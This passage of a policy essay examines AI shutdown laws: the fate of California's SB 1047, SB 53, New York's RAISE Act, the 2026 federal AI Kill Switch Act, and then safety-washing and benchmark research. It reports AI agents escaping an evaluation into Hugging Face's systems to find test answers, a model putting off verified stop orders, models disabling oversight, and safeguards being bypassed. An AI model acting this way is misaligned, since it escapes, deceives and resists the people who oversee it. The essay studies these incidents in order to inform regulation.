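Open-source developers publish their models so that anyone can download and change them. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that the kill switch would destroy this practice, because developers cannot control a model once they have released it. In June the start-up investor Y Combinator called the requirement a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", according to GZERO Media. Steven Tiell of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told the same outlet that the bill was "a good start". But he thought it assumed that developers would have some control over models derived from their own.

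They were right that the developer cannot stop a downloaded copy, but whoever owns the computer can. If the copy runs in a rented data centre, the data centre's owner can switch it off, and the bill's clause on computing clusters would have required operators of large ones to be ready to do so. Neither the developer nor a data centre owner could have shut down a copy running on the user's own machines.

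Whether the bill banned open-source release depended on the draft. Under the literal reading of the April text, no developer could have published a covered model and still complied. The 5 June text largely removed the problem for models under standard public licences, and the 20 June text partly brought it back. After August the problem no longer applied to the clause, since developers only had to be able to stop what they controlled.

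Li made her criticism after the June rewrite and before the final amendments. Brookings lists the scope of the kill switch among four subjects on which opponents misrepresented the bill, but calls it "more ambiguous" whether her claim was a misrepresentation. The limit on derivatives suggested that she was wrong, but the unqualified phrase "a covered model" gave her some support. Brookings also says that earlier drafts unambiguously required developer control. That is hard to reconcile with the phrase "custody, control, or possession of a person" in the April text, so some early critics may have had a stronger argument than Brookings allows.

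Opponents had weaker arguments on the other three subjects. Some said developers would have to guarantee that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, but the bill at that point required "reasonable assurance", which explicitly did not mean certainty. Others warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse, but the bill referred to perjury, which in California requires a deliberate lie. Many said the bill would burden small start-ups, which were far below its cost threshold. The legislature nevertheless replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and dropped the reference to perjury. Brookings thinks the false claims about certainty probably contributed to the first of these changes.

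The final bill's duty of reasonable care, rather than its shutdown clause, could still have discouraged open-source release. A jury might have decided that a developer who published a dangerous model had not taken reasonable care to prevent critical harm. Brookings notes that people could strip the safeguards from leading open-source models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. It adds that existing negligence law may already expose developers to the same risk.

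Li and Mowshowitz had noticed the same conflict from opposite sides. A law cannot let developers publish their models and also require an off switch that reaches every copy. The legislature chose to allow publication, which meant that some copies would keep running after a "full" shutdown. Someone arguing from reliability rather than catastrophe would face the same choice, for example if they wanted developers to be able to withdraw a model with a dangerous fault from everyone using it.

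An advocate of reliability could avoid the conflict by putting the duty on whoever runs the model. The wholesaler can stop its own copy. But this would extend the rule from a few very large developers to every business that uses an agent, and many of those businesses belong to associations that lobby against regulation.

### What the opposition and the votes suggest

Some of the bill's opponents plainly despised the people behind it. A post by From the New World warned of control by "unelected decels", an insult for people who want to slow AI down. Opponents could also have connected the bill with fear of extinction through one of its sponsors, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. In 2023 the center had published a well-known statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Distrust of the catastrophe premise therefore probably added to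 the opposition. Yet the same post also complained about the cost of compliance, the advantage to large companies and the treatment of open source, and those complaints could apply to a bill that had nothing to do with catastrophe.

The formal opposition hardly mentioned the premise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 19 registered opponents, almost all of them companies or business associations, including insurance firms and a land title association. The Chamber of Commerce objected to vague requirements, harsh penalties and liability for other people's use of a model. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said the bill would entrench the largest developers. Neither argued that catastrophe was impossible. They may have thought so privately and chosen arguments more likely to persuade legislators, just as an advocate who fears catastrophe may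 talk about stray orders instead. Their stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of their motives, but better evidence of what they expected to persuade legislators.

Some critics of the bill's technical requirements objected mainly to something other than shutdown. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, an open letter against SB 1047, mentions "shutdown capability for models" in passing as one of the bill's many requirements, then concentrates on a different problem. A later letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, objects to unclear requirements and calls the bill an attack on open source.

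The amendments also suggest that the catastrophe premise was not the main obstacle. Between March and August, Wiener and his colleagues limited the bill to more expensive models, narrowed the shutdown clause, weakened enforcement and abandoned a proposed regulator. They kept the list of critical harms, perhaps because preventing those harms was the bill's purpose. But if the catastrophe premise had been the main obstacle, there would probably have been some pressure to replace it with a more ordinary reason, and the June analysis records none from the business groups it quotes.

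The focus on catastrophe may have made the bill easier to pass. Because Wiener wanted to prevent only enormous harms from the largest models, he could exempt small companies and universities. If he had justified the off switch by pointing to stray orders and missing wages, there would have been no obvious reason to limit it to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

The bill's stated focus on catastrophe also did not prevent a broad coalition from forming. The Service Employees International Union's California council and the Latino Community Foundation supported the bill alongside several AI safety groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, offered support if the legislature made changes. Some of these groups may have cared more about the bill's whistleblower protections or its planned public computing cluster. Still, the bill attracted organisations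 that usually work on wages, communities and civil liberties, concerns close to those of many AI ethics researchers.

Most legislators who voted supported the bill too. The Senate first approved it by 32 votes to 1. At the end of August it passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate again by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Votes against it in the Senate rose from one to nine, although amendments had made it milder. Publicity is a more likely cause of the increase than the catastrophe premise alone, which had been there from the start. Mowshowitz, in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, recalls that the bill had received relatively little attention until a wave of objections appeared on Twitter and Substack.

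These votes already tell against the simple claim that lawmakers reject catastrophe language. Two chambers passed the bill, and one official stopped it.

### The reasons in the veto message

In his three-page veto message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought the bill would burden large models even when people used them for basic tasks, because it did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted regulation to be based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

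Governor Newsom did not object to the shutdown clause in his veto message, which does not mention shutdown, a kill switch, open source or liability. The message's phrase "false sense of security" refers to the models the bill left out, not to whether an off switch would work.

Newsom also did not reject the catastrophe premise. He told the senators that he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He may have said this to soften the veto, but if he had wanted to dismiss fears of catastrophe as speculative, this was an obvious place to do it.

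Newsom's veto message still offers some support for the reliability framing. He preferred rules based on "demonstrable risks", and said he had signed over a dozen bills in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks posed by AI". He wanted the law to consider where people use a system and what it decides, as the EU's AI Act does when it requires a stop button. The reliability argument naturally leads to such rules because it starts from failures in particular uses. Records of ordinary failures would also have met his demand for evidence more easily than predictions about models that nobody had trained.

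Newsom objected to how the bill selected models. A law with the same purpose could select them differently, for example by requiring an off switch for any AI system capable of shutting down a regional power grid, whatever its size. That law would answer his objection about deployment while still relying on a catastrophe premise. His objection would apply in full, however, to a reliability rule that covered only models costing over $100 million.

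Companies had raised the objection to size thresholds months earlier. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 2 April, quotes a coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce. The coalition complained that the bill equated size with risk, and so overlooked small but malicious models while imposing costs on responsible large ones. Newsom's argument is very similar. He may have accepted the coalition's case, reached the same view independently, or used the argument to justify a decision he had made for other reasons.

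Wiener answered by telling the same committee that a model's average performance rises fairly predictably with the computing power used to train it. The largest existing models had used about 10²⁵ operations, and tests on them had found warning signs of hazardous capabilities but not the capabilities themselves. He therefore set the threshold at the point where developers would go beyond anything they had tested. That is a reason to test larger models, but it doesn't justify ignoring smaller ones in dangerous settings.

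### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. The law explicitly addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

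SB 53 does not require developers to build a shutdown capability. It mainly requires them to publish information and report incidents. Large developers must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. They must also describe how they would respond to a critical safety incident, and they could mention an off switch there.

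SB 53 kept the catastrophe premise but dropped the shutdown duty. If catastrophe language had made SB 1047 unacceptable, SB 53 should have failed as well. The newer law is more explicit about loss of control, the subject most relevant to shutdown, since SB 1047's list of critical harms did not mention a model evading control.

SB 53 also casts doubt on Newsom's stated reasons for the veto, because it uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which is still a test of size, not of where people use a model. Newsom might reply that a size threshold matters less when the duties are light. He could also say that he now had the evidence he wanted. After the veto, he had asked a group of experts, co-led by Li, to study how to regulate advanced AI, and its June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting.

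SB 53 changed SB 1047's duties more than its premise. SB 1047 would have required annual audits and an off switch, and it would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has none of these provisions. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, compared with at least $10 million for the first serious violation under SB 1047's formula. Companies and the governor seem more likely to have objected to SB 1047's requirements than to the reason for them. This fits best with the doubts about scope and liability, although open source may also have mattered.

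New York's RAISE Act took a similar approach. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 aimed to prevent critical harm, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. It required large developers to write safety protocols and prohibited them from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of such harm, but it did not require a shutdown capability. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

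New York's legislators knew what had happened in California and may have left out a shutdown requirement for that reason, so New York is not a fully independent test. But they evidently did not decide to avoid the subject of catastrophe.

### How much one veto can establish

SB 53 differs from SB 1047 in too many ways to show that the shutdown clause was the problem. Newsom's veto message didn't mention shutdown, so he might plausibly have signed a version of SB 53 that kept the clause and dropped only the audits and the prohibition on release. Wiener may have dropped the clause only because the new bill was about transparency, and a requirement to build a shutdown capability did not belong in it.

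There is also no version of SB 1047 without the catastrophe premise for comparison. Such a bill might have attracted fewer hostile bloggers and more opposition from small businesses. The closest comparison is Montana's bill, which lost its shutdown duty even though the reasons for it were mainly ordinary. Lawmakers in both states ended up requiring companies to describe how they manage risk, but not to have an off switch. This is consistent with companies resisting a duty to build and maintain an off switch whatever the reason for it. However, Montana's bill was mostly about the right to use computers, and its sponsor did not face a campaign like California's.

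Newsom alone decided to veto the bill, and his public explanation may have been incomplete. His correspondence with companies and the bill's sponsors would be better evidence of his reasons than a message written for publication. Even a full account of those reasons would be weak evidence about legislators elsewhere, who now have a federal kill-switch bill to consider. It would be even weaker evidence about a foundation deciding whether to fund shutdown research, because SB 1047 would have required developers to build an off switch but would not have funded research on how to make one work.

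## The AI Kill Switch Act of 2026

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, less than two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The act would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical means to stop their systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to stop its systems, a decision SB 1047 would have left mostly to developers.

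### A trade order and a break-in

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all its users. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify security flaws and show how to exploit them. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models. British customers lost access without warning. The department lifted the controls later in June.

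The department had relied on export-control law, which mainly exists to keep sensitive technology from going abroad. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules on when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Lieu (2026) made the same complaint in *AI is already too powerful*, writing that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure" and that officials had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

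The July break-in at Hugging Face began during what OpenAI called an "internal evaluation" of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents that escaped the test and entered Hugging Face's working systems ran on a version of GPT and a model that OpenAI had not yet released. According to Lieu, they were looking for the answers to the test, and several had exchanged messages about weaknesses they had found.

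OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, and Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days later. Their press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to both incidents. But the text Lieu's office published, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The Commerce Department's order could have prompted the drafting. The break-in almost certainly came too late to have done so, though it gave the sponsors a good moment to introduce the bill.

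### Which companies and models the bill covers

The bill covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company that runs the system must also offer it to others, for example through a hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The food wholesaler therefore has no duties under the bill, but the company that supplies the model behind its purchasing agent might.

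Read literally, the revenue condition leaves an odd gap for new models. If a company releases a model in March 2027 and earns $3 billion from it by December, the bill does not apply to that model until January 2028, because the company earned nothing from it in 2026. By then the company may already have replaced it. The same reading would probably have left out Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which were new in June 2026.

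The Department of Homeland Security could close the gap by changing the bill's definitions, for instance to count revenue from all of a company's models together. Acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), it would have to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that. Roll Call reports that CISA would also decide which incidents count, but the bill doesn't explicitly give it the power to redefine those.

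### What a company would have to be able to do

A covered company would have to be able to stop its system from producing output, revoke users' access to it, and shut it down altogether. It would also have to be able to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that it or Homeland Security considered risky. This targeted suspension is an improvement on SB 1047, whose full shutdown would have cut off every customer at once. If the wholesaler's agent went wrong, the developer could suspend only the wholesaler's account, though it still could not recall a payment that the agent had already sent to a bank.

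The sponsors describe the response as graduated, but the bill only requires CISA to "consider" making companies have milder measures available, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. CISA could decide not to require that last measure, which comes closest to requiring a safe state. If an older model took over the wholesaler's ordering, the schools would still get their milk on Monday.

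The bill does not require anyone to rehearse a shutdown. CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, and would verify a company's compliance after ordering it to act. Unless CISA adds a testing requirement in its rules, a company might first discover in an emergency that its switch does not work. Even then, a technical defect that breaches the bill's requirements would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it.

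The bill also raises the problem of copies, which occupied California's legislators for months. SB 1047 eventually required developers to stop only the copies they controlled. Lieu and Moran's bill has no such limit and does not define "shut down". If a company sold access to a model and also published its weights, it could not stop the copies that other people had downloaded. CISA could address this by rule, since it must consider how companies release weights when it updates the definitions, but the bill does not specify how.

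### From an incident to a shutdown order

A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. That may be soon enough to learn from a failure, but it is far too slow to stop one like Knight Capital's, where the firm built up its disastrous trading positions in 45 minutes.

Before ordering a company to act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident and could range from suspending one account to shutting down the system. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied.

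Suppose the Secretary orders a company to suspend a model at noon on a Monday. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the company waits until that deadline, the Secretary has until the following Monday to answer, and the request is considered denied if no answer comes. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before anyone had to review it, and much longer before a judge did.

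The maximum fine is $2 million a day for breaching the bill's requirements and $20 million a day for breaching its emergency provisions. A company that barely meets the revenue condition earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so each day of defying an order could cost it about two weeks of that revenue. The fine would be a much smaller share of the largest developers' revenue. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that the bill would also make developers legally responsible for harm done by their software, but the bill's text creates no such liability.

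### What counts as an incident

Homeland Security could issue an order after any of four kinds of event.

| Covered incident | Harm required | What officials would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with it | None | That someone gave the instruction and someone or something obstructed it |
| Unintended conduct that does serious damage | Ten deaths or $100 million | The damage, its cause, and that the developer or operator did not intend the conduct |
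| Concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None | That the system hid a capability, an intention or an action |
| A "loss-of-control scenario" | None | That the system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend |

Investigators can establish deaths, financial losses and sabotage of an instruction mostly from records. These triggers also fit the reliability argument well. A loss the size of Knight's would easily exceed $100 million. Concealment is harder to prove because investigators have to distinguish a system that hid an ability from one that failed to show it.

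A loss-of-control scenario is the broadest trigger and the hardest to apply. The bill's examples include a system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions without permission, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. But the list is not exhaustive, and the definition sets no minimum harm. When the purchasing agent took money from payroll to pay a supplier, it could be described as pursuing a goal the wholesaler never intended, or as pursuing the intended goal of full shelves by unacceptable means. If officials preferred the first description, a transfer of a few thousand dollars could justify a federal order to the company that made the model. The proportionality requirement would limit what they could order, but they could still issue an order.

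The bill requires shutdown capability and creates shutdown authority, but it treats a failure of shutdown compliance only as a trigger for other provisions. Developers would not have to train their models to accept a stop order or measure how often the models do so. If a covered model confirmed that a customer's stop order was genuine but put it off anyway, as Kimi K3 did in Biyani and colleagues' tests, its developer would probably have to report the incident. That gives developers some reason to improve compliance, but also some reason not to look for failures, since the 15-day reporting period starts only when a company becomes aware of one.

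### Whether the Hugging Face break-in would have counted

A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. The exclusion makes sense because Biyani and colleagues recorded hundreds of failures to stop, and researchers would have good reason to test less if each failure could bring a federal order. But the Hugging Face break-in began in a test, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover such an incident.

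The best argument that it would relies on the definition of red-teaming, which requires the testing to take place in a controlled environment and simulate real conditions. OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's working systems, and those systems were real rather than simulated. On this reading, the test legally ended when the agents got out.

OpenAI's lawyers would have a good argument that "other structured testing" need not take place in a controlled environment. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that meets certain conditions, including a controlled environment, so "other structured testing" must mean testing that does not meet all of them. OpenAI was still running a structured test when the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, even though it had lost control of the environment.

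If Homeland Security won that argument, it would still need a trigger. No deaths were reported, and Lieu mentions neither damage on the scale of $100 million nor an order to stop that the agents resisted. The remaining triggers are concealment, which would require evidence of what the agents hid, and loss of control. OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack Hugging Face, but it had prompted them to find and exploit weaknesses. Lieu writes that the model was "just trying to finish its homework", which sounds more like an intended goal pursued by terrible means. The department could reply that breaking out of isolation amounted to changing a safety restriction without permission, which is one of the bill's examples.

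The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and one of the models involved was still unreleased. The incident would probably count only if officials could attribute it to the version of GPT and that version met the revenue condition.

A court could decide the case either way. To be sure of covering it, the sponsors could end the exclusion as soon as a system affects people or computers outside the test, and extend the bill to models that a company uses only internally. The date stamp suggests that the drafters finished the text before they heard of the break-in, which may explain why it fits the case so badly.

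The June incident fits the bill's definition of a covered incident no better. Researchers had found a way to misuse Fable 5, but they had not reported that it resisted shutdown or pursued a goal of its own, and the published accounts mention no deaths or large losses. The press release promises a remedy for models with "insufficient guardrails", but weak safeguards alone are not a covered incident. The bill also would not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls in the same way again.

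### Alarming speeches and ordinary duties

Lieu and Moran warn in the heading of their press release about AI systems "that can cause catastrophic harm", and Lieu says in the release that powerful systems can "go rogue" and resist human intervention. Neither "catastrophic" nor "rogue" appears in the bill. Its duties concern accounts, access and incident reports, much as the EU's trading rules concern unexecuted orders. Only two parts of the bill clearly point to larger fears: the loss-of-control trigger and a reference to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, which CISA must consider when it updates the definitions.

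Lieu describes a power to act against a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The bill lets Homeland Security act only after an incident has occurred, however great the risk beforehand, but the incident may be far smaller than a catastrophe. Someone persuaded only by the risk of catastrophe might be surprised by how small an event could trigger an order. The usual worry about reliability framing is that a modest argument hides a larger aim, but here Lieu makes an alarming argument for a rule that also covers modest failures.

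The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, makes catastrophic risk part of the legal test. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Officials could therefore act before any harm occurred, and against an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face break-in, but only if they could show a danger on that scale.

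Lieu also makes most of the reliability argument. In his August article he compares AI agents with factory machines, subways and jet skis, all of which have kill switches, and with the cars, toys and food that regulators take off the market. He writes that if he sends his son to buy milk with $4 and the price has gone up to $5, the boy will come home without milk rather than rob a bank, but an agent fixed on its goal might rob the bank. He also mentions an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April. In the press release, Moran speaks of "achievable policy" and does not mention catastrophe.

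The bill's supporters also differed in their reasons for backing it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network predicted that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win more customers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill a commonsense safeguard against catastrophic harm. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI mentioned malfunctions and serious harm as well as loss of control. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, emphasised national security and tests in which models tried to disable their own oversight.

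Connor Leahy, who had earlier argued that people who hide their fear of extinction behind milder proposals are lying, endorsed the bill on behalf of ControlAI. In the press release he called it "common sense" and added that more work was needed on the risk of human extinction. That addition is much like the extra sentence in the consultant's memo. The sponsors published it, so they evidently did not think it would lose them too much support.

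These endorsements are a small incompletely theorised agreement, in which groups support the same measure for different reasons. But the groups already worked on AI policy or safety, and none is an AI company, business association or civil rights group. The endorsements show that people already concerned about AI can unite behind an off switch, which is easier than winning over people who distrust them.

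### Objections and replies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes several objections in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He expects companies to do only what the rule requires, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Companies could still exceed a legal minimum, and competition on safety had not kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. But the objection has some force against this bill, because a company could satisfy a vague duty with a switch it has never tried under realistic conditions, and tell its customers that it complies with federal law. An annual test would make this harder.

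Thierer also doubts that the government could use its power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He is probably right, because the Secretary must consult two other officials and may not hear of an incident for two weeks. In a fast attack, the company would have to use its own switch. The government's power would be more useful against a company that knows about a continuing danger and refuses to act.

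He also worries that American companies will fall behind Chinese ones, which US law does not govern. How much the duty would slow a company down depends on whether it can already shut off its systems. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that most AI laboratories have ways to do this, according to The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026). If so, the duty would require little new work from them, but it would also add little capability. The bill would then mainly give the government authority over switches that already exist.

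Other critics fear the damage a shutdown could do. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece by lawyers and technologists that the University of Florida republished from the *Washington Examiner*, warns that the switch would create new risks for critical infrastructure. Power grids and financial systems are closely connected, so abruptly stopping an AI system they depend on could cause further failures. Someone who gained control of the switch could do this deliberately. The sponsors can answer that the bill requires officials to consider disruption to infrastructure and keep their orders proportionate. This answer would be stronger if the bill also required backups and set security standards for the switch.

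The same opinion piece rejects science-fiction scenarios and uses the reliability argument against an off switch, asking lawmakers to concentrate on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. The security researcher Gary McGraw takes a similar view of the Hugging Face break-in. He blames it on a "very badly engineered" test environment rather than runaway AI, and he wants companies to disclose more about how they build and test their models. As in Knight's case, prevention may look like the better option, so an advocate of shutdown has to show that prevention will sometimes fail.

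Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, takes the risk of human extinction seriously but objects to relying on a kill switch. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports that he told CNN a kill switch will not work in the long run. The bill does little to address this objection, because it assumes that the company's controls will work against the system. It could still be useful for less capable systems, as long as nobody mistakes it for a solution to the harder problem of controlling more capable ones.

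The most difficult objection concerns who should decide. Klaassen and Frazier think lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would operate an AI kill switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified. Lieu and Moran's bill gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with two other senior officials. All three answer to the president. The Secretary could turn off anything from one account to a model that millions of people use. The bill is weakest on when using the switch would be justified, since the loss-of-control trigger could cover many minor failures. An administration that disliked a company could look for such a failure and use it as a pretext.

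Thierer regards this as a threat to free speech. Similar fears helped to end a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", according to Reason. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, wants companies rather than any government to control the switch. But a company loses revenue whenever it stops a popular model, and its customers and investors may urge it to wait. Knight's staff kept trading while they looked for the fault, despite strong reasons to stop. A compromise would let the government order a suspension that lapses after a few days unless a judge extends it, and would set a minimum harm for the loss-of-control trigger. The bill has neither safeguard. Its main protections against abuse are the proportionality requirement, a report to Congress with no deadline, and a court review that begins only after the order takes effect.

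### Progress in Congress and the companies' positions

The bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If Congress does not pass it by then, it lapses and he will have to introduce it again.

In the Senate, a Republican tried in mid-September to fast-track a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems, but one other Republican objected and blocked it. It is unclear whether that bill had the same wording as Lieu and Moran's. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed, and President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump's remark suggests that catastrophe language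 could lose the bill votes among his allies. But he also objected to strong regulation because of its effect on business, and a milder argument would not remove that objection.

The bill's prospects should improve in January. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth most senior post. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moran will help lead a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety, which plans to assess AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will join the House. But Trump can still veto the bill, and the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan is reworking, may compete for the same votes.

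AI companies have supported the idea of a kill switch more readily than this bill. Clark told the BBC that a switch may need to be mandatory, but left its technical requirements and enforcement to public debate. Anthropic did not immediately comment on Lieu and Moran's proposal, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has endorsed human-controlled switches for stopping agents in an emergency. Its co-founder Bill Gates thinks a switch is "not enough" and prefers continuous automated monitoring, though a company needs monitoring to know when to use a switch. None of them rejected an off switch outright or committed their company to accepting federal shutdown orders.

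### What may have opened the door

Lieu and Moran's bill has not succeeded yet, but it gained a Republican co-sponsor and national attention while Lieu spoke openly about catastrophic harm, which suggests that lawmakers were not waiting for a reliability argument. The clearest change since the California veto is that lawmakers can now point to actual incidents. WLRN reports that members of both parties proposed bills particularly after the Hugging Face break-in. Two other House members, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, cited the break-in when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency develop ways to find, track and control AI agents. That bill may be closer to what the wholesaler's clerk needs than a switch on the developer's side.

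Newsom's change of position also fits this explanation. In 2024 he asked for regulation based on evidence. On 18 September 2026 he ordered an expert panel to study measures including a kill switch for advanced AI, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). But AI company leaders and former employees had publicly warned of catastrophe within days of his order, and their warnings may have influenced him as much as the incidents did. He also criticised the federal government for failing to act, which gave him a political reason for the order.

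People worried about reliability can cite the break-in as a containment failure that harmed another company, and people worried about catastrophe can cite it as an early example of AI agents escaping human control. Lieu described it both ways in the same article. Lawmakers can respond to the incident without choosing between these descriptions, so their support for an off switch is weak evidence of which argument would have persuaded them if the break-in had not happened.

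## Safety-washing and false assurance

When a law, contract or funder requires an off switch, a company can supply one that works only when nothing resists it. Customers who trust the switch may then give their agents more money and wider access than they otherwise would. Critics who say that reliability framing invites safety-washing fear that it will win support for undemanding tests, and that companies will present passing them as proof of control.

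### Two uses of the word

In *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) proposed the title word by analogy with "greenwashing". He expected that as AI alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would portray themselves or their projects as "more alignment-friendly than they are". He mentioned a company that was training models to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, though he knew it only from the company's website.

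Claims about a product can be safety-washing even if the product is useful and its seller is sincere. Scholl thinks that greenwashing often does some good, as when hotel signs discourage guests from having their towels washed, and that some of the people behind the signs care about the environment. Similarly, an off switch that stops nine runaway agents in ten is much better than none, but a vendor who leads customers to expect it to stop all ten is safety-washing.

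Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Safetywashing*, use the word more narrowly, to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. A developer does this if it releases a larger model that answers more questions correctly and reports the higher score as progress in "truthfulness". Advertising an untested kill switch as proven fits Scholl's definition but not this one, because the switch involves no gain in capability.

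### Separating safety from capability

Ren and colleagues wanted to know how many safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks) mainly measure how capable a model is. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, put the scores on a common scale, and found the weighted combination that captured the most variation between models. This combination, called the first principal component, accounted for about 71% of the variation. They used each model's value on it as its capabilities score.

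They then ranked the models by capabilities score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. Their measure was Spearman's correlation. If no two models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1)

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100%, unrelated rankings give about zero, and exactly opposite rankings give −100%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

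| What the safety benchmark tested | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer, including following instructions (two benchmarks) | 62% and 79% |
| Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Hard questions used in research on scalable oversight (two benchmarks) | 78% and 89% |
| Social bias (three main benchmarks) | −37% to 33% |
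| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards (three benchmarks) | −43% to −28% |
| Not simply repeating the answer a user prefers | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks (three benchmarks) | −88% to −81% |

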